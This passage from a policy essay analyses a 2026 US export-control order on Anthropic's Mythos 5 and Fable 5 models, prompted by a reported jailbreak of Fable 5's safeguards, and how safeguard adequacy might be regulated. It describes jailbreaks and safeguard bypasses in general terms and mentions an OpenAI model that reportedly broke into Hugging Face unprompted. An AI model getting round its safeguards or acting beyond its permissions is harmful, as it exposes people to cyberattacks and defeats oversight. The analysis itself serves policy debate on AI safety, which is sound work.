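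Officials considered the failure more serious. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides had shown a jailbreak that made a cyber weapon operable. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export law only after the company refused. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in Dawn, reports that Lutnick cited a different risk in his letter, that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* adds that the Amazon report convinced officials that people would soon jailbreak Fable 5 and gain access to abilities Anthropic had called dangerous.

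Anthropic's tests don't fully answer this last worry. Only the safeguards keep Mythos 5's abilities from Fable 5's users, so a gap in them matters even if the people who found it gained nothing valuable from it. On 12 June the officials had a credible report, and the model was only three days old, so there was no long record of how its safeguards behaved. They might reasonably have feared that a technique that worked for repairing code would also work for writing exploits.

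Officials could check whether the technique exposed an ability unique to Mythos. Anthropic says it did not, and officials have published no evidence that it did. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, the Commerce Department's export control office, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review of the decision and that the law required none, as S&P Global (2026) reported. The Amazon report was a good reason to investigate over a weekend, but it is weak public evidence for shutting down both models worldwide.

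It is also unclear whether Anthropic refused a reasonable request. If Sacks's account is right, the company could have avoided the order by doing on 12 June what it started doing soon afterwards. Politics may have influenced the order too. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over an earlier blacklisting, that the defence secretary celebrated the order, and that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities.

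### The open letter and the price of the fix

Researchers had two months to criticize a draft rule in 2015, but they learned of the 2026 controls after these had taken effect. On 14 June, 54 security chiefs, practitioners and vendors asked Lutnick and the national cyber director to lift the controls and commit to an open and scientific process for assessing AI risks. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) lists Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, and Joe Levy, who runs the security company Sophos, among the signatories. The number of signatories later passed 100.

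The signatories repeated two arguments from 2015. They said the jailbreak only allowed secure code review, which is defensive work, and that attackers could get the same help elsewhere. According to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, they called models of this class "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic's tests support this assessment for the work in the Amazon report, but it is too broad as a claim about exploitation in general. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 turned Firefox crashes into working exploits ten times as often as Opus 4.8 did, and Anthropic says it finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model.

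Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, so her first prediction was wrong if blocking one technique counts as a fix. Her second prediction was right, since Anthropic said that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but not how much more often.

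The fix's benefit to the public is doubtful. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration, so unless its own safeguards block the request, the user gets roughly the same answer from a weaker model. The fix mainly protects against someone extending the technique to tasks that only a Mythos-class model can do.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

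Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which BIS sends to tell one company in confidence that it now needs a licence for something. BIS doesn't have to invite comments first, and it had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Lutnick cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence agencies in listed countries.

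Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as an unprecedented extension of export law from transferring technology to merely using a model. For it to be lawful, all of the following had to be true:

- A model is the kind of item that export law covers.
- Letting people use the model over the internet exports that item or releases it to them.
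- The department may demand a licence for every foreign national in the world.

Export law covers "technology", which it defines as information needed to develop, produce or use another item. Model weights fit this definition fairly well, and Rozenshtein calls them the cleanest fit. But the letter controlled "the model", and Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick did not identify which listed items the model is needed to develop, produce or use. The regulations' definition of technology does include the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 at the latest, when it can't have meant anything like Claude.

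The dispute over access depends on what counts as a release. If an engineer at Anthropic sends the weights to a colleague in Paris, that is an export. If a French engineer works with the weights in San Francisco, the company has released them to a foreign person, which is a deemed export to France. A customer in Paris who sends Fable 5 a prompt receives text but never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code.

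*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that calling this exchange a release is a considerable stretch. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a release has to reveal the technology, so potential access is not enough. It had also told companies in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that cloud services were not exports. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, says that in the bureau's view a company could let foreigners use software on an American server, provided they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

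The essay anticipates that the department might cite distillation and reply that access amounts to a slow release if a foreign laboratory can train its own model on the answers. The essay responds by comparing this with object code, the form of a program that a computer can run but people can hardly read. A skilled person can work backwards from object code to something like the readable source code that programmers wrote, yet the rule on deemed exports excludes object code. If the possibility of laborious extraction doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make access to a model one.

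This argument is strong on the text of the rules but weaker on the danger. Alibaba's thousands of fraudulent accounts show that distillation happens on a large scale. But Zhipu gave up on copying Fable's cyber skills, which suggests that the provider's safeguards partly determine how much a foreign laboratory can extract.

Congress has also acted as if the law did not cover remote access. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled items. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today, but that inference isn't conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm a power an agency already has.

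Five months after the letter, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) drafted a more cautious rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in foreign data centres. Under the rule, in force since 19 November, exporters need a licence to ship the chips if they know that a data centre will use them to supply large amounts of computing to such companies. If a data centre starts supplying these companies after the chips have arrived, its owner or operator needs a licence, and centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get one. Remote access can therefore require a licence even when nothing is shipped, but the requirement applies to chips that export law already controlled. The Wiley alert concludes that the rule narrows the old position on remote access without entirely overturning it.

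### Treating each answer as the controlled item

Rozenshtein suggests that the controlled technology may be the answer the model gives, which would avoid the problem of release. If a user abroad asks how to turn a flaw in a mail server into a dependable exploit, and the model explains, the explanation may be information needed to develop intrusion software, which the Wassenaar entries cover. The provider has clearly released that explanation to the user. If the same user asks for help with a sorting function, the provider exports nothing controlled.

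On this theory, a misuse classifier partly fills the role of a licensing officer, because it stops controlled information from reaching people who have no licence for it. Whether a provider breaks the law then depends on how well its safeguards work, as Rozenshtein concludes. A ban on all foreign access would need a preventive justification, namely that the safeguards are too weak to block the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether this was true.

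The Harvard Law Review essay replies that Lutnick's letter did not rest on this theory, since it named the two models and no category of answers. Users also have, at most, potential access to answers the model has yet to produce, and BIS does not count potential access as a release. The 2017 Wassenaar text exempts technology exchanged to disclose or analyse a vulnerability, so many answers about flaws might fall outside the control anyway. The theory could support an order to keep exploit-writing help from certain users, but it is a poor basis for one that also stopped a Canadian from asking Fable 5 to summarise a contract.

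The order's worldwide reach was hard to defend under any legal theory. The regulation on military intelligence applies to a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the order covered foreign nationals of every country. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials some factual basis for fearing misuse by foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for such a broad licence requirement.

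An exception for software that is already widely disseminated gave Anthropic a possible defence. Using it would have been awkward, because the company would have had to argue both that opening Fable 5 to the public had disseminated it and that giving people access releases nothing.

The essay also considers sanctions law, which the Treasury already uses to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But that law bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

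### A repealed control and a dropped lawsuit

Lutnick might have avoided some of these problems if the models had been on the control list. The Biden administration had created an entry for model weights, 4E091, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It covered only closed models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, and required a licence to send their weights anywhere in the world. The bureau would have reviewed every application with a presumption of denial, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

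BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, but it left the text in the regulations. The rule of November 2026 removed the entry, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. So at the time of the letter, 4E091 was still in the regulations, but the government had publicly abandoned it. Even if enforced, it would not have solved the access problem, because it applied to weights, which Fable 5's users never receive. It was also based on the amount of computing used in training, which is at best a rough guide to what a model can do in a cyberattack.

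On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, filed a suit in federal court in Washington that might have settled some of this. The company asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026). It argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, and that the model's answers were protected informational materials. Members of Congress had already questioned this new use of export law in a letter of 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

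Legion dropped the case after access returned. One of its lawyers, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), said the case had always been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge ruled on that, so it remains unsettled whether BIS has the power to license access to a model. A company that receives such a letter still faces the same penalties if it guesses wrong about that power.

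### A control that depended on a safeguard

An ordinary entry on a control list depends on what an item can do. The Wassenaar definition depends on whether a program can defeat a device's protections, and 4E091 was based on how much computing had gone into a model. The American licence exception of 2021 also takes into account the buyer and the buyer's purpose. None of these assessments changes when the maker improves a filter.

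The order on Fable 5 worked differently. The department acted after learning of a flaw in a safeguard, and relented after Anthropic had fixed the flaw and CAISI had tested the result. Anthropic reported no change to the underlying model between 12 June and 30 June, so Fable 5 could presumably still write the same exploits, but it had become harder for a stranger to get one.

Mythos 5 complicates this reading. The Amazon report was about Fable 5's safeguards, yet Lutnick placed export controls on both models and released Mythos 5 first, although it had fewer filters. Its relevant safeguard was the list of approved organisations. The department seems to have accepted screening of users for Mythos 5 and screening of requests for Fable 5, which is sensible, since either can keep a dangerous ability away from attackers. The officials never stated this as a principle, and Anthropic's promises of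 cooperation may have mattered as much as the classifier. In the 26 June letter, which Axios saw and reported on in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick credited the company's engagement with "significant progress" and noted its commitment to work with the government on future releases.

An export control prompted by a report of a bypass can punish the wrong developer, because a model without safeguards has nothing to bypass. Moussouris complained that other American models had fewer guardrails than Fable 5 and almost the same abilities, yet nobody controlled them. The UK AI Security Institute had needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The government could answer that a bypass matters more when the model is more capable, and that the model behind Fable 5's safeguards was the most capable. That is a fair reply, but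 it means that a rule has to weigh the model's ability together with the strength of its safeguards, and a report of a bypass measures neither very well.

### What a rule on safeguards would have to specify

A legislator who wanted to make adequate safeguards a legal condition would first need a test of adequacy, and the choice of test would have decided the Fable 5 case.

| Possible test | Fable 5 on 12 June | Main difficulty |
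|---|---|---|
| Nobody can bypass the safeguards in any way | Fails | Every current model fails |
| Testers find no universal jailbreak | Passes, by Anthropic's account | The result depends on how long and how well the testers try |
| No known bypass gives attackers more than other available models do | Passes, if Anthropic's comparison is right | The standard loosens each time an open-weight model improves |
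| The safeguards stop a set share of a standard collection of attacks | Depends on the share | Developers can train against the collection |

Reddie argues that perfect resistance is impossible and that a law requiring it might be incompatible with having useful models. That argument rules out the strictest test in the table, even though that test comes closest to how the department acted in June.

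A threshold also requires enough evidence to show that a model meets it. Suppose the law tolerated a failure rate of *f* for a given technique. If a tester makes *n* independent attempts and the safeguards block them all, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below *f* once

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)}$$

For a rate of 1%, that takes 299 blocked attempts in a row, and for 0.1% it takes 2,995. If one attempt gets through, the number needed for the 1% standard rises to 473. An automated test can run this many attempts, so a regulator could easily verify a claim such as Anthropic's "over 99%". But the calculation covers only a technique that the tester already knows, and doesn't show how long a skilled attacker would need to invent another. For that, the law could only require a certain amount of expert effort, such as a number of hours by people with a record of breaking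 other models.

An independent party has to test the safeguards. In June, a company that competes with Anthropic supplied the finding, officials acted on it without an interagency review, and the public learned from Anthropic what CAISI had concluded about the safeguards. The rule would have to specify who may report a bypass, who checks the report before the government acts, and whether the tester publishes its results.

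It would also need a duty to patch, with a deadline that depends on the severity of the bypass and a statement of what happens in the meantime. Shutting down a model while its maker repairs it makes sense if attackers are already using a universal jailbreak. If a bypass yields only what Claude Haiku can already do, a shutdown mostly harms the defenders who lose the model. Anthropic complained after the episode that governments had no agreed standard for when to act, so it proposed a severity scale.

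A rule that penalized only missed attacks would also push every developer towards the widest possible safety margin, because blocking a hospital's security team would carry no penalty. The classifier would then be overbroad, as the controls proposed in 2015 were. The law would therefore have to limit wrong blocks too, perhaps by requiring providers to measure and publish how often they refuse verified defenders.

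### The executive order and the bills

The executive order of 2 June sets up voluntary cooperation and does not legally require safeguards, so a developer that declines to have its safeguards tested breaks no law. The order also creates a clearinghouse through which agencies handle information about software vulnerabilities. The department's letter, ten days later, imposed a far heavier burden than anything in the order. According to CyberScoop, Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush, said on LinkedIn that the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

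Anthropic's promises to the government come closer to the list above. They name testers, give them access to the safeguards as well as the model, and include a duty to report serious jailbreaks and share the fixes. They set no pass mark or deadline and bind only Anthropic. The company says it wants regulation to apply such rules equally to all leading developers. Days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism, but his proposal leaves open what "unacceptable" means.

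In Congress, the Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority over remote use of controlled technology, which would answer the question that Legion's lawsuit left open. But the power to license access would not set a standard for safeguards, and officials could use it just as they used the June letter. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in July, responds to a different failure. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) traces the bill to the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face without any customer trying to get past a refusal.

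BIS could also act without Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features of AI models that concern it and publish them under a temporary control number reserved for newly controlled items. Developers would then know in advance what requires a licence. But if BIS listed only what a model can do, a developer with excellent safeguards would need the same licence as one with none, so the rule would give developers no incentive to improve their safeguards.
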